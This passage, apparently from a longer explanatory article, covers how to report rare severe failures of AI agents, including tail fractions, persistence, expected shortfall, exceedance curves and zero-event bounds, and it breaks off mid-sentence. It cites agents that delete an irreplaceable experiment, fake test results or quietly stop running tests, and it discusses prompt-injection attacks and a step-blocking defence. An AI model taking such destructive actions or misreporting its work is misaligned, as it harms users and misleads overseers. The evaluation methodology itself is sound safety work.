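# Reporting rare severe failures of AI agents: what counts, tail fractions, skewness and kurtosis can and cannot show about persistence

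## What does a report of an agent's severe failures leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own. It runs a command, opens a file or clicks a button, reads the result, and decides what to do next. A long task can take hundreds of actions. Nearly all are harmless, but a few may be seriously bad, such as deleting a database or faking a test result. Developers and outside evaluators usually summarise these rare failures in a single figure: a count of bad actions, the percentage of actions that were bad, or a measure of how far the worst scores lie from the rest. None of these figures depends on the order of the actions, so an agent that fails occasionally and recovers each time can receive the same figure as one that starts failing and does not recover.

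A *run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from start to stop, and a *turn* is one action by the agent and the response it gets. Research groups use different names for these. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a run a "trial" and its full record a "transcript" or "trajectory". Many papers call a turn a "step".

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a run that the grader scored as solved even though the agent had destroyed weeks of computation. The agent was building a software project when the machine ran out of disk space. To make room, the agent cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

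An evaluator can measure such an event by giving every turn a *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the turn was. On a scale from 0 to 100, reading a file might get 0, a clumsy command that wastes a minute 5, and deleting the experiment 100. The evaluator also chooses a *severity threshold*, the loss at or above which a turn counts as severe. With a threshold of 50, the deletion is a *severe turn* and the clumsy command is not. The *tail fraction* is the number of severe turns divided by the total number of turns. If the deletion was the only severe turn in a run of 200 turns, the tail fraction is 0.5%.

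Many evaluations don't score individual turns. They report only a pass rate, the share of runs that end in success, and the disk-clearing run would raise it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its own tests, warns that pass rates show how often agents fail but not why. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a final label also does not record when a run became unrecoverable, or whether the agent missed a chance to recover. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of benchmarks that emphasise the end result. Scoring every turn gives the evaluator a record of when things happened throughout the run, but averaging the scores discards that timing.

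### How often, how bad, how long

A single figure tends to blur three properties of an agent's failures: their frequency, their severity and their persistence.

Frequency is how often severe turns occur, and the tail fraction measures it directly. Severity is how bad those turns are. The average loss over all turns, another common summary, mixes the two, so it can be the same for agents that most people would want different safeguards for. For example, the mean loss is 2 for an agent that does something catastrophic (loss 100) on one turn in fifty, for one that makes a minor error (loss 10) on one turn in five, and for one that is slightly wasteful (loss 2) on every turn.

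Reporting both frequency and severity removes that confusion. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) does this for simulated robots, one of which had a speed limit of 2.5. The paper gives the percentage of steps on which a robot broke its limit and the average amount by which it exceeded the limit. These numbers don't show how long each violation lasted. A robot that ran too fast for fifty steps in a row would get the same two numbers as one that exceeded the limit on fifty separate steps by the same amounts.

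Persistence is whether the bad behaviour lasts. A *failure episode* is an unbroken stretch of severe turns within one run. The failure is *isolated* if the episode lasts one or very few turns and the agent then returns to ordinary behaviour. It is *persistent* if the episode lasts many turns or until the run ends.

Reliability engineers have long measured how often failures happen separately from how long they last, using the mean time between failures and the mean time to recovery. *MTTR-A* (2025) adapts both to systems of several cooperating agents. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) defines a deviation rate (the fraction of steps that leave the correct path), a recovery success rate, and an average recovery latency (the number of steps from the first deviation to the return). The latency averages over successful recoveries only, so an agent with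 one quick recovery and nine permanent failures would have a low average latency, and only its recovery success rate would show the problem. The paper also leaves tasks without deviations out of its recovery figures instead of counting them as perfect recoveries.

"Isolated" describes the agent's conduct, so an isolated failure can still do permanent damage. If the agent in the disk-space example behaved properly on every later turn, its failure was isolated, but the experiment was still lost. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in an audit of their runs, and 75% of them were irreversible. Persistence is also different from failing the task. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered when the agent goes on to solve the task, which is sensible for their purpose. But under that definition, a run with one severe failure followed by eighty faultless turns has not recovered if the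 task stays unsolved.

### Agents A and B

An example with two invented agents shows the difference exactly. Each agent makes ten runs of 100 turns, or 1,000 turns in total. An ordinary turn has a loss of 0, a severe turn has a loss of 100, and the severity threshold is 50.

Agent A has two severe turns in every run, each with an ordinary turn immediately before and after it. Agent B has nine clean runs. In its tenth run it behaves well for 80 turns, and then turns 81 to 100 are all severe.

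| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe turns | 20 | 20 |
| Tail fraction | 2% | 2% |
| Mean loss | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation of loss | 14 | 14 |
| Largest loss | 100 | 100 |
| Runs with a severe turn | 10 | 1 |
| Failure episodes | 20 | 1 |
| Longest failure episode | 1 turn | 20 turns |

An evaluator would normally publish the first five rows, and the agents have the same values on all of them. Their skewness and kurtosis, two measures of the shape of a distribution, also match.

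In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple resource-management tasks in ten independent runs of 100 steps each. Both models are now well out of date, but the problem the researchers had in summarising their results is still relevant. Failures began at different steps in different runs, and sometimes concerned different objectives, so the patterns were "difficult to see in aggregated plots alone". The researchers ended up reading the logs by hand. In one run, the model did well for 41 steps before it began driving one quantity far past its target.

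### Why the figures have to agree

To compute a mean or a tail fraction, the evaluator pools all 1,000 of an agent's losses without labels for the run or turn each came from. Agents A and B each have 980 losses of 0 and 20 losses of 100, so any calculation that uses only the pooled losses must give the same result for both.

Statisticians call a statistic *permutation-invariant* when it keeps its value however one shuffles the data. In symbols, a statistic T of the losses x₁, x₂, …, xₙ is permutation-invariant if

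T(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = T(x_σ(1), x_σ(2), …, x_σ(n))

for every reordering σ of the positions 1 to n. The mean qualifies because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The tail fraction qualifies because it is the mean of a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each severe turn. The median, the maximum and every percentile qualify because one can compute them after sorting the losses from smallest to largest, and sorting erases the original order. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to place 20 severe turns among 1,000, from perfectly even spacing to one solid block, and each of these statistics has the same value for all of them. Someone who knows only that value cannot work back to the arrangement, and adding a second or a tenth permutation-invariant statistic to the table does not help.

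Restoring the run labels distinguishes these two agents, because agent A has ten runs with a severe turn and agent B has one, but it doesn't establish persistence. Agent B's bad run has 20 severe turns in a block at the end. If they had occurred at every fifth turn instead, the counts would be the same, even though the agent would have repeatedly returned to ordinary behaviour. Establishing persistence therefore requires the order of turns within the run.

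Internet engineers dealt with this problem over two decades ago. *One-way Loss Pattern Sample Metrics* (Koodli and Ravikanth, 2002) compares two streams of 500 data packets, each with five losses, or packets that never arrive. In one stream the missing packets are numbers 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. In the other they are 100, 175, 275, 290 and 400. The loss rate is 1% in both. A program that plays speech or video can often hide a gap by extrapolating from the packets just before it, but it does this worse when there was another gap shortly before, as happens at packet 290. Koodli and Ravikanth therefore proposed counting loss periods, which are unbroken stretches of missing packets, and recording the length of each. They warn that the count alone can mislead, because a single period may be a long burst. The lower rows of the table above apply the same idea to agents, where A has twenty failure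 episodes of one turn each and B has one episode of twenty turns.

The tail fraction is still accurate, since both agents took a severe action on 2% of their turns, and for some purposes it is enough. A company that pays a fixed sum to clean up after each severe action would pay the same for A as for B. The pooled figure is also useful for checking whether a new version of an agent commits fewer severe actions than the old one. But a reader who takes "2% of turns" to mean "occasional slips" is making a claim about the order in which the severe actions occurred, and the tail fraction provides no evidence for that.

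### What the operator should do about it

Suppose a company wants to deploy one of these agents and can afford one safeguard.

Agent A needs a check on individual actions, because its severe turns occur singly during otherwise good work, and the turns before and after don't reveal them. A second model or a human could review each risky command, block the two bad ones in each run and let the other 98 turns go ahead. The review must happen before the command executes, because one turn later the directory is already empty.

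For agent B, the company needs to notice that the run has changed and stop it. A simple rule that halts a run after two severe turns in a row would stop that run after turn 82 and prevent 18 of the 20 severe turns, without affecting the nine clean runs. The same rule would never halt agent A, because no two of A's severe turns are adjacent. A stricter rule that halts a run at its first severe turn would prevent 19 of agent B's 20 severe turns but only half of agent A's, one per run, and it would cut short every run agent A makes. If A's first severe turn in a run came at turn 30, the rule would prevent one later severe turn but also lose 69 ordinary ones.

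Checking single actions would also give some protection against agent B, but it would work less well. If a reviewer catches 90% of severe actions and the misses are independent, two severe actions get through on average for either agent. Independence is doubtful for agent B, because the reviewer sees twenty bad actions in a row from the same broken situation, and whatever fooled the reviewer at turn 81 may well do so again at turn 82. Even if the reviewer caught every severe action, the run would no longer be doing anything useful.

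*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the right remedy depends on detail hidden by an average, though in this case the detail is where an agent fails, not when. It describes two imaginary agents with identical scores, one of which has trouble repeating an action on the same kind of screen and the other moving on to the next. The researchers then tested eight real agents on six apps and websites. Extra guidance at the screens where an agent failed most raised its rate of correct steps by 2.8 percentage points on average, while guidance at every screen lowered it by 3.2 points. The gain from targeted guidance was modest, and shrank to 1.88 points on runs held out from the analysis, but no overall score would have predicted the harm from guidance at every screen.

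Factories use separate charts for the two jobs. According to the manual for SAS's statistical software, each point on a Shewhart chart reflects a single sample, and a point outside fixed limits triggers an alarm. A cumulative sum chart, or cusum, uses every sample so far. JMP's *Cumulative Sum Control Charts* says the cusum is better at finding small, sustained shifts and the Shewhart chart suits sudden, large ones. But Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, holds that a cusum can outperform a Shewhart chart on sudden shifts too.

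Agent B's jump from loss 0 to loss 100 at turn 81 is so large that either chart would register it at once. But at that turn agent B looks exactly like agent A, with one severe turn after a stretch of ordinary ones, so an operator has to see turn 82 to know which kind of failure has begun.

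## What does a severity threshold hide?

Every turn by agents A and B is either harmless, with loss 0, or severe, with loss 100, so an evaluator could set the severity threshold anywhere between those values and get the same tail fraction. Most agents also have turns with intermediate losses, such as a sloppy edit or a skipped test, and for them the tail fraction depends heavily on the threshold.

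With the threshold at 50, a loss of 49 has the same effect on the tail fraction as a loss of 0, and a loss of 51 has the same effect as a loss of 100. The tail fraction therefore stays the same if all of an agent's severe turns worsen from 60 to 100, or if all of its ordinary turns go from 0 to 45.

### Agent C

A severity threshold can hide a lot of loss, as a third invented agent shows. Like A and B, agent C makes ten runs of 100 turns. In every run, its loss is 0 on turns 1 to 50 and 40 on turns 51 to 100. It could be a coding agent that stops running its tests halfway through each task and never resumes. This is *sustained degradation*, which means that performance gets worse during a run and stays worse, whether or not any turn reaches the severity threshold.

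With the threshold at 50, C has no severe turns, so its tail fraction is 0%, against 2% for A and B. An evaluator who ranks agents by tail fraction therefore puts C first, even though its mean loss is 20, ten times that of A or B. Lowering the threshold from 41 to 40 raises C's tail fraction from 0% to 50%, leaves the other two at 2%, and moves C from best to worst.

Duration measures that count only severe turns have the same weakness. By such a measure, Agent C's longest failure episode is zero turns, although each of its runs ends with 50 bad turns in a row. Agent B's single episode lasted 20 turns.

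The mean is not enough to decide which agent is worse either, because it mixes frequency with severity. Someone who mainly fears a deleted experiment could reasonably prefer C. But readers of a table that shows only the tail fraction can't tell that there is a choice to make.

### A small shift and a large jump

A tail fraction can also exaggerate a change. Suppose an agent's losses follow a normal distribution and the severity threshold is three standard deviations above the mean. Then 0.135% of turns are severe. A new version of the agent does everything slightly worse, so the mean loss rises by half a standard deviation. The threshold is now two and a half standard deviations above the mean, and 0.62% of turns are severe, more than four times as many as before.

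Severe turns have become 4.6 times as common, but no new kind of failure has appeared. The whole bell curve has shifted slightly to the right, and because the curve is so thin near the threshold, a small shift adds many turns relative to the few already past it. For the same shift, the multiplier grows as the threshold moves outwards, from 1.9 at one standard deviation to 2.9 at two and 7.3 at four.

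The size of the increase also depends on the shape of the distribution. An exponential distribution's tail thins out more slowly than a normal distribution's, and a shift of half a standard deviation multiplies its severe fraction by about 1.65 at any high threshold. Agents' losses are unlikely to be normally distributed, since most turns have losses at or near zero, so the figure of 4.6 is only an illustration. Still, a reader who learns only that severe turns have quadrupled can't tell whether the agent has acquired a dangerous new habit or become slightly worse at everything.

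### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have a similar problem with rare large losses. They usually choose what share of cases to treat as the worst and measure how bad those are, instead of choosing a loss and counting the cases that exceed it.

The simplest such measure is a quantile, which banks call *value at risk*. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define it as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with a chosen probability β. In symbols, for a loss L,

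VaR_β = min { v : P(L ≤ v) ≥ β }

Common choices of β are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. At 95%, the value at risk is 0 for agents A and B, because 98% of each agent's turns have a loss of 0. For C it is 40, because only half of its turns have a loss of 0. Value at risk at this level therefore reflects the degradation in C that the count missed, but not the losses in A and B. At 99% the order reverses, with 100 for A and B and 40 for C.

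But value at risk is itself only a boundary. As Acerbi and Tasche (2001) point out in *Expected Shortfall*, it gives the minimum loss among the worst cases and ignores how far the other losses exceed it. If A's severe turns had a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, A's value at risk at 95% would still be 0.

Value at risk can also violate sub-additivity, the property that the risk of two things together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks. This is one of four properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, say a measure of risk should have. Suppose an agent uses two tools on each turn, and each independently causes a loss of 100 on 4% of turns. The 95% value at risk of either tool alone is 0, because it fails on fewer than 5% of turns. At least one tool fails on 7.84% of turns, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. A company that used this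 measure to approve each tool separately would therefore have approved a combination that it would have rejected if it had measured the two together.

*Expected shortfall* avoids both problems. It is the mean loss over a stated worst share of cases, and Rockafellar and Uryasev call it conditional value at risk. To compute it from recorded turns, an evaluator sorts the losses from worst to best, x₍₁₎ ≥ x₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ x₍ₙ₎, and averages the first k of them:

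ES = (x₍₁₎ + x₍₂₎ + … + x₍ₖ₎) / k, where k = (1 − β) × n

Each of the three agents has 1,000 turns, so the worst 5% is the worst 50. For A and B, those are 20 turns with loss 100 and 30 with loss 0, so the mean is 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40. For C, they are 50 turns with loss 40, so the mean is also 40. Expected shortfall at this level therefore reflects C's degradation, but it is the same for all three agents.

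| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail fraction, threshold 50 | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| Mean loss | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 1% | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The three-way tie depends on the choice of 5%. A and B look worse than C over the worst 1% of turns and better over the worst 10%, so an evaluator who reports two or three levels can distinguish C from the others. No level distinguishes A from B, because expected shortfall doesn't depend on the order of the turns either.

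Tied values can cause errors when computing expected shortfall from agent data. A common shorthand describes expected shortfall as the mean of the losses at or above the value at risk. This works when losses vary continuously, as Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed "for simplicity", but fails when many turns share one score. Agent A's value at risk at 95% is 0, and all 1,000 of its turns are at or above 0, so the shorthand gives 2, the overall mean. Averaging only the losses strictly above 0 gives 100. For C, Rockafellar and Uryasev's integral formula would give 400, ten times C's largest loss, because it divides the total of 500 tied losses by 50.

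The sorted average avoids this, and so does another formula in the same paper, which finds expected shortfall as the smallest value of

F(v) = v + (1/k) × Σ max(xᵢ − v, 0)

over all choices of v. For A the minimum is at v = 0, where F is 0 + 2,000/50 = 40. For C it is at v = 40, where no loss exceeds v and F is 40 + 0. In both cases the v that gives the minimum is the value at risk, so one calculation yields both measures. The follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extends the theory to discrete losses and finite samples, which is the situation of anyone with a log of scored turns.

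Expected shortfall is also steadier than value at risk. The choice of level is still arbitrary, but Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that expected shortfall changes continuously with the level, whereas value at risk can jump. Between the 97.9% and 98.1% levels, Agent A's value at risk jumps from 0 to 100, while its expected shortfall rises only from about 95 to 100.

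### Step-by-step risk in agents

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to language-model agents. Its system, TAS, assigns each step a penalty, estimates how large the penalty could be in the bad outcomes of a proposed action, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

To calculate the cost, a set of rules first sorts each tool call into one of four levels (low, medium, high and critical), with base costs of 0.5, 2, 6 and 12. Tool names containing "search" or "read" suggest low risk, and names containing "delete" or "payment" suggest high risk. A call is critical if it matches two danger words, or one plus either an outside recipient or a substantial amount of personal data. The rules then multiply the base cost by 0.8 for a read-only action or 2.2 for an irreversible one, and increase it further for outside recipients, personal data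 and risky tool names. A low-risk read has a cost of 0.4, while a critical, irreversible action with an outside recipient has a cost of about 47.5 before any increase for personal data or the tool's name. A language model, GPT-5-mini, also rates the call, and TAS combines the two ratings.

These costs keep much of the information that a severe-or-not label would discard, but they also depend on thresholds. For example, if a call has one danger word and no outside recipient, raising its personal-data score from 0.30 to 0.31 moves it from high to critical and doubles its base cost.

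To decide whether to allow an action, TAS samples 200 possible outcomes, scores them all, and takes a weighted mean of roughly the worst 5%. If this estimate exceeds what remains of a budget of 20 for the whole run, TAS rejects the action and has the agent try another. After several rejections, it ends the run with a safe reply. Each step that goes ahead uses up part of the budget. Worse outcomes get larger weights, so the measure is "spectral", a generalisation of expected shortfall. But with the published settings, the heaviest weight is only about 5% greater than the lightest, so the measure is very close to ordinary expected shortfall.

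Pan and colleagues tested TAS with four older models (Llama3-70B, Qwen2-72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2) under direct prompt injection, in which an attacker adds malicious instructions to the user's request. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 76.9% of the time with no defence and 45.2% with TAS. On tasks without an attack, the agents did about as well with TAS as without it, but TAS more than doubled the computation.

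The most relevant experiment replaced the tail measure with a plain average of the sampled costs. Attacks then succeeded 78.9% of the time on average, so the defence had stopped working. This supports the argument that an average can hide rare, high-cost outcomes. But the comparison may overstate the tail measure's advantage, because the mean of all 200 samples is never higher than the mean of the worst few. If the budget stayed at 20, the average-based version had a much looser limit, and lowering its budget to match would have made the test fairer. Removing the weights also raised the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 40.4% to 67.5%, which is hard to explain because the weights were nearly equal.

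Pan and colleagues also drew *tail quantile curves*. They ran the same workflow with TAS and with four comparison methods, scored every step with the same scorer, and plotted cost threshold against tail probability. Each curve shows, for example, the cost that the worst 1% or 5% of steps reach. For all four models under direct prompt injection, the comparison curves climb steeply at the left-hand end, where the rarest and highest-cost steps are, while the TAS curve stays low. The paper describes the shape of this difference but gives no numbers for it, so it doesn't establish how much rarer a step of, say, cost 12 became with TAS.

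The curves also appear to come from the same scorer that TAS uses to decide what to block, so they are not independent evidence. A filter that removes steps with bad scores will leave few of them, whether or not the scores are accurate. The drop in successful attacks is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the scorer.

As a check on the risk evaluation, Pan and colleagues report a false negative rate of 3.9% and a false positive rate of 36.7% for TAS with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, another benchmark. But for every method they compare, the false negative rate equals the attack success rate, and the false positive rate equals 100% minus the task completion score. Even the undefended agent has a false positive rate of 43.3%, though it has no evaluator to flag anything. These rates describe the outcomes of runs and don't show how accurately TAS scores a single step.

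### The exceedance curve

Swapping the axes of a tail quantile curve gives an *exceedance curve*, which answers the problem of the arbitrary threshold most directly. For every possible threshold t, it shows the fraction of turns with a loss of at least t:

S(t) = (number of turns with loss ≥ t) / (number of turns)

The tail fraction is one point on this curve. For agents A and B, the curve is flat at 2% for every threshold above 0 up to 100. For C, it is 50% up to a threshold of 40 and 0% after that. The two curves cross at 40, so whether C ranks above or below A and B depends on the threshold. When one agent's curve is lower than another's everywhere, the choice of threshold can't reverse their ranking.

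The other measures can also be computed from the curve. When no loss is negative, the area under the curve is the mean loss, which is 2% × 100 = 2 for A and B and 50% × 40 = 20 for C. Value at risk at 95% is the loss at which the curve first drops to 5% or less. Acerbi and Tasche show that expected shortfall is the average of the quantiles over the chosen tail. Agent A's worst 5% consists of 2% at loss 100 and 3% at loss 0, so its expected shortfall is 40.

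The curve can also show why severe turns became more common. In the earlier example, the severe fraction rose from 0.135% to 0.62% when every loss increased by half a standard deviation. It would have risen by the same amount if the mean had stayed the same and the losses had become 20% more spread out. It would also have done so if about one turn in 205 had become a new kind of disaster, with a loss five standard deviations above the old mean, and nothing else had changed.

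| Threshold, in old standard deviations above the old mean | Before | Everything slightly worse | Wider spread | New kind of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.1% | 50% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 20.2% | 16.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.62% | 0.62% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 0.043% | 0.49% |

An evaluator with a threshold at three standard deviations gets 0.62% in all three cases, but the other rows of the table easily distinguish them. A general worsening shows up most clearly in the top rows, which cover ordinary turns. A new kind of disaster barely changes those rows but accounts for most of the bottom one. The developer would want to respond to the two problems differently, perhaps by undoing a recent training change for a general worsening and by finding and blocking a specific action for a new kind of disaster.

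Plotting the fractions on a logarithmic scale helps make the rare end readable, because on an ordinary scale 0.003% and 0.49% both look like zero. Even the full curve does not show the order of the turns.

### When a fixed line is right

Despite all this, there are good reasons to choose one threshold in advance and report the fraction above it.

Some harms either happen or don't, such as an agent sending the customer list to a stranger. A company that has promised never to do this wants to know how many times it happened, and a count is more useful to it than an average that includes a few dozen clumsy commands.

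Counting severe turns also requires fewer assumptions about the scores. An evaluator only has to decide which turns cross the threshold. A mean or an expected shortfall also depends on how far apart the scores are, and those distances are often guesses. If a reviewer decided that C's bad turns deserved a 20 instead of a 40, C's expected shortfall would halve, but its count of severe turns would still be zero. Scoring a critical tool call as exactly twice as bad as a high-risk one is also a judgment. If Pan and colleagues had set the base cost of critical calls at 60 instead of 12, their tail averages could have been very different, even though the number of critical calls would have been the same.

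Someone who sets the threshold after seeing the results can choose one that gives the answer they want. C's developer could set it at 41 and report that the agent had no severe failures, while a competitor could set it at 40 and report that half of C's turns were severe. Both claims would be arithmetically correct. The evaluator can prevent this by writing down the threshold before the runs.

The same concern applies to the settings of a defence. Pan and colleagues tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 and tail cut-offs from 0.25 to 0.99, then chose a budget of 20 and a cut-off of 0.95 because they balanced safety and usefulness well. They ran that search on the same four models and under the same type of attack as the main results, so these settings may perform somewhat worse on fresh tasks than reported.

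An evaluator can fix the severity threshold in advance and still publish the exceedance curve alongside the fraction above it. Fixing the threshold protects that fraction against selective reporting, and the curve shows whether a different threshold would change the conclusion. C's developer could still report zero severe turns, but readers would also see the curve's flat stretch at 50%.

A severity threshold can hide a worsening if it moves with the losses. "Deletes data that has no backup" means the same thing for every version of an agent, but "three standard deviations above the mean" changes if the evaluator recalculates the mean for each version. In the bell curve example, the threshold would then rise by half a standard deviation along with the losses, the severe fraction would stay at 0.135%, and the report would not show the worsening.

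## What do counts and fractions establish, and how firmly?

After fixing a severity threshold, an evaluator still has to choose whether to count turns, stretches of turns or whole runs, and which total to divide by. The evaluator also usually has only a few runs to generalise from.

### Turns, episodes and runs

An *affected run* is a run with at least one severe turn. Agents A and B each have 20 severe turns in 1,000, but A has ten affected runs and B has one.

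To judge whether one affected run in ten is surprising, suppose that every turn had a 2% chance of being severe, independently of the other turns. A run of 100 turns would then have no severe turns with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, and would be affected with probability 87%. On average, eight or nine of ten runs would be affected, and the chance of one or none would be about one in nine million. Independent failures at a steady rate would therefore almost never produce a concentration like B's. A's result is unremarkable, since such failures would affect all ten runs about 24% of the time.

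But B's severe turns could still have been scattered within its bad run. If they had occurred at random, they would have formed about 16 separate failure episodes, most of them one turn long.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, severe turns scattered within the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe turns | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Affected runs | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Severe turns per affected run | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Failure episodes | 20 | 1 | about 16 |
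| Severe turns per episode | 1 | 20 | about 1.2 |

Only the episode rows distinguish the two versions of B, and a change in one turn can alter an episode count. If turn 90 of B's bad run had a loss of 40 instead of 100, it would fall below the threshold, and the single 20-turn episode would become two, of nine and ten turns. Few people would say the agent had recovered at turn 90. The average episode length can also mislead, because it may not be close to the length of any actual episode. For example, an agent with nine one-turn episodes and one 20-turn episode has an average of 2.9 turns.

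The first row of the table is the product of the second and third. A's 20 severe turns are 10 affected runs times 2 severe turns per affected run, and B's are 1 times 20. An evaluator who reports both factors shows how many runs go wrong and how badly. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a hurdle model to make a similar split for ordinary task scores. It reports the share of runs that fail to clear a minimum hurdle separately from the consistency of scores among the runs that clear it.

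### The denominator

Suppose an operator notices the trouble in B's bad run and stops it at turn 85. The record now contains 5 severe turns out of 985, so the tail fraction falls from 2% to 0.5%. The agent has not changed, and one run in ten is still affected.

The lower figure fairly describes the harm under supervision, because the operator prevented 15 severe turns, but it is a poor guide to what the agent tends to do when nobody intervenes. Because the run was stopped, we also know only that the episode would have lasted at least five turns, a loss of information that statisticians call *censoring*.

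Long harmless runs also lower the tail fraction. If B's nine clean runs had lasted 1,000 turns each instead of 100, perhaps because the tasks were longer or the agent opened files one at a time instead of in batches, the fraction would be 20 out of 9,100, or 0.22%. An evaluator can avoid this dilution by computing the fraction for each run and averaging the ten results. That average would still be 2%, because nine runs have a fraction of 0%, one has 20%, and every run has the same weight.

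Counting affected runs creates the opposite problem, since a longer run has more opportunities to go wrong. If each turn had an independent 2% chance of failure, 64% of 50-turn runs would be affected, compared with 87% of 100-turn runs and 98% of 200-turn runs. An agent that takes twice as many turns to do the same work can therefore look worse by the count of affected runs but better by the tail fraction. Readers need to know run lengths to interpret either figure.

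### How medical trials count harms

Doctors who test a new drug also have to decide whether to count patients or events, and have argued about it for longer. The CONSORT guidelines, which more than 500 medical journals endorse, list what the report of a randomised trial should contain. Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues (2023) set out the requirements for reporting harmful effects in *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration*.

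The guidance requires authors to state whether they are reporting the number of participants with at least one event or the number of events per unit of time at risk, and whether they included recurrent events. A count of participants treats a patient who had one headache the same as a patient who had one every day. Junqueira and colleagues warn that reporting only the proportion of participants with a harm may conceal how often the harm happened.

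Under a later edition, CONSORT 2025, authors should report both. According to the EQUATOR Network's *27. Harms*, they should give the number of participants at risk in each group, the number who died, the number who withdrew because of harms, the number with at least one harm event and, where appropriate, the number of events. For an agent, the closest equivalents are the number of runs, the number of runs someone stopped because of a failure, the number of affected runs, and the number of failure episodes.

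Early stopping can distort rates in drug trials, as it can in agent tests. Patients who suffer harms often leave, so those who stay on a drug longest may be those who tolerate it well, and a rate per month of treatment can then understate the drug's harms. Similarly, an evaluator who halts each run at the first sign of trouble will collect most of the turns from runs that were going well. Junqueira and colleagues therefore ask authors to report exposure time and any differences in follow-up, and to explain how the analysis handled the duration of events. They add that harms that recur over a long period can damage a patient's quality of life even when none of them is serious. Agent C's 50 mediocre turns in every run are a comparable case.

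Junqueira and colleagues also recommend reporting both relative and absolute differences when comparing rare events. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, 31 of 4,717 patients on the drug had severe hypoglycaemia, against 55 of 4,715 on a placebo. The drug group's risk was 0.56 times the placebo group's, or 44% lower, but the absolute difference was only half a percentage point. A developer who announces that a new agent has "44% fewer" severe turns should likewise say whether the fraction fell from 20% to 11.2% or from 0.02% to 0.0112%.

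The guidance strongly advises against reporting only the harms above a cut-off, such as "grade 3 or above", and recommends that authors who do use one fix it in advance. Publishing the exceedance curve would serve the purpose of this advice.

Having a guideline hasn't guaranteed good reports. Junqueira and colleagues examined 13 reviews covering 522 trials and found that authors followed individual items of the guideline's previous version, from 2004, between 9% and 69% of the time. Reporting had improved only slightly since then.

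### When the count is zero

CONSORT Harms also tells authors to report zero events explicitly, because a missing count could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody looked. Even when no failures are observed, there may still be a real risk, and how large it could be depends on how many independent chances the agent had to fail.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the limit for small medical trials. If the true chance of an event is π and the patients are independent, the chance of seeing no events in n patients is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of π at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

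π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If π were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. For n above about 30, the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

If an agent has no severe turns in 1,000, the formula with n = 1,000 gives an upper bound of 0.3% of turns. If those turns came from ten runs, the formula with n = 10 gives an upper bound of 26% of runs. The first bound is valid only if turns are independent, and the second only if runs are independent.

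The first calculation is badly wrong for an agent like B. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of ending in 20 severe turns, so that 2% of all turns are severe in the long run. The chance of ten clean runs is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. In those tests, the evaluator would report with "95% confidence" that fewer than 0.3% of turns are severe, when the true figure is almost seven times as high. The bound on runs would still be correct, since the true rate of 10% is below the 26% bound.

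We have to assume how many severe turns an affected run would contain to convert the bound on runs into a bound on turns, because nobody has seen an affected run. If it would contain 20 in 100, as B's did, then 26% of runs corresponds to 5.2% of turns.

Ruling out small risks takes many runs. To say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 runs without a failure. The number rises to 299 for a rate below 1% and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. Small samples can still be useful when the risk is large. Carter and Woolson use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients at some doses. If seven patients received a protective treatment with the drug and none lost hearing, doctors could say with 90% confidence that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment was below 31%.

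*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine medical studies, adds that readers who see a count of zero should ask how thoroughly the study looked for harm, how many patients it included and for how long. The formula doesn't account for thoroughness. If a scorer notices only half of an agent's affected runs, ten apparently clean runs give an upper bound of 52% instead of 26%.

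### How much information a run contains

An analysis can treat turns in the same run as partly dependent. They share a task, a set of files and a history of earlier actions, so they tend to resemble one another, but they are rarely identical.

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, measures the resemblance. It is 0 if two turns from the same run are no more alike than two turns from different runs, and 1 if all turns within each run have the same loss. To see its effect, consider the sum of the losses in a run of m turns. If each loss has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum is

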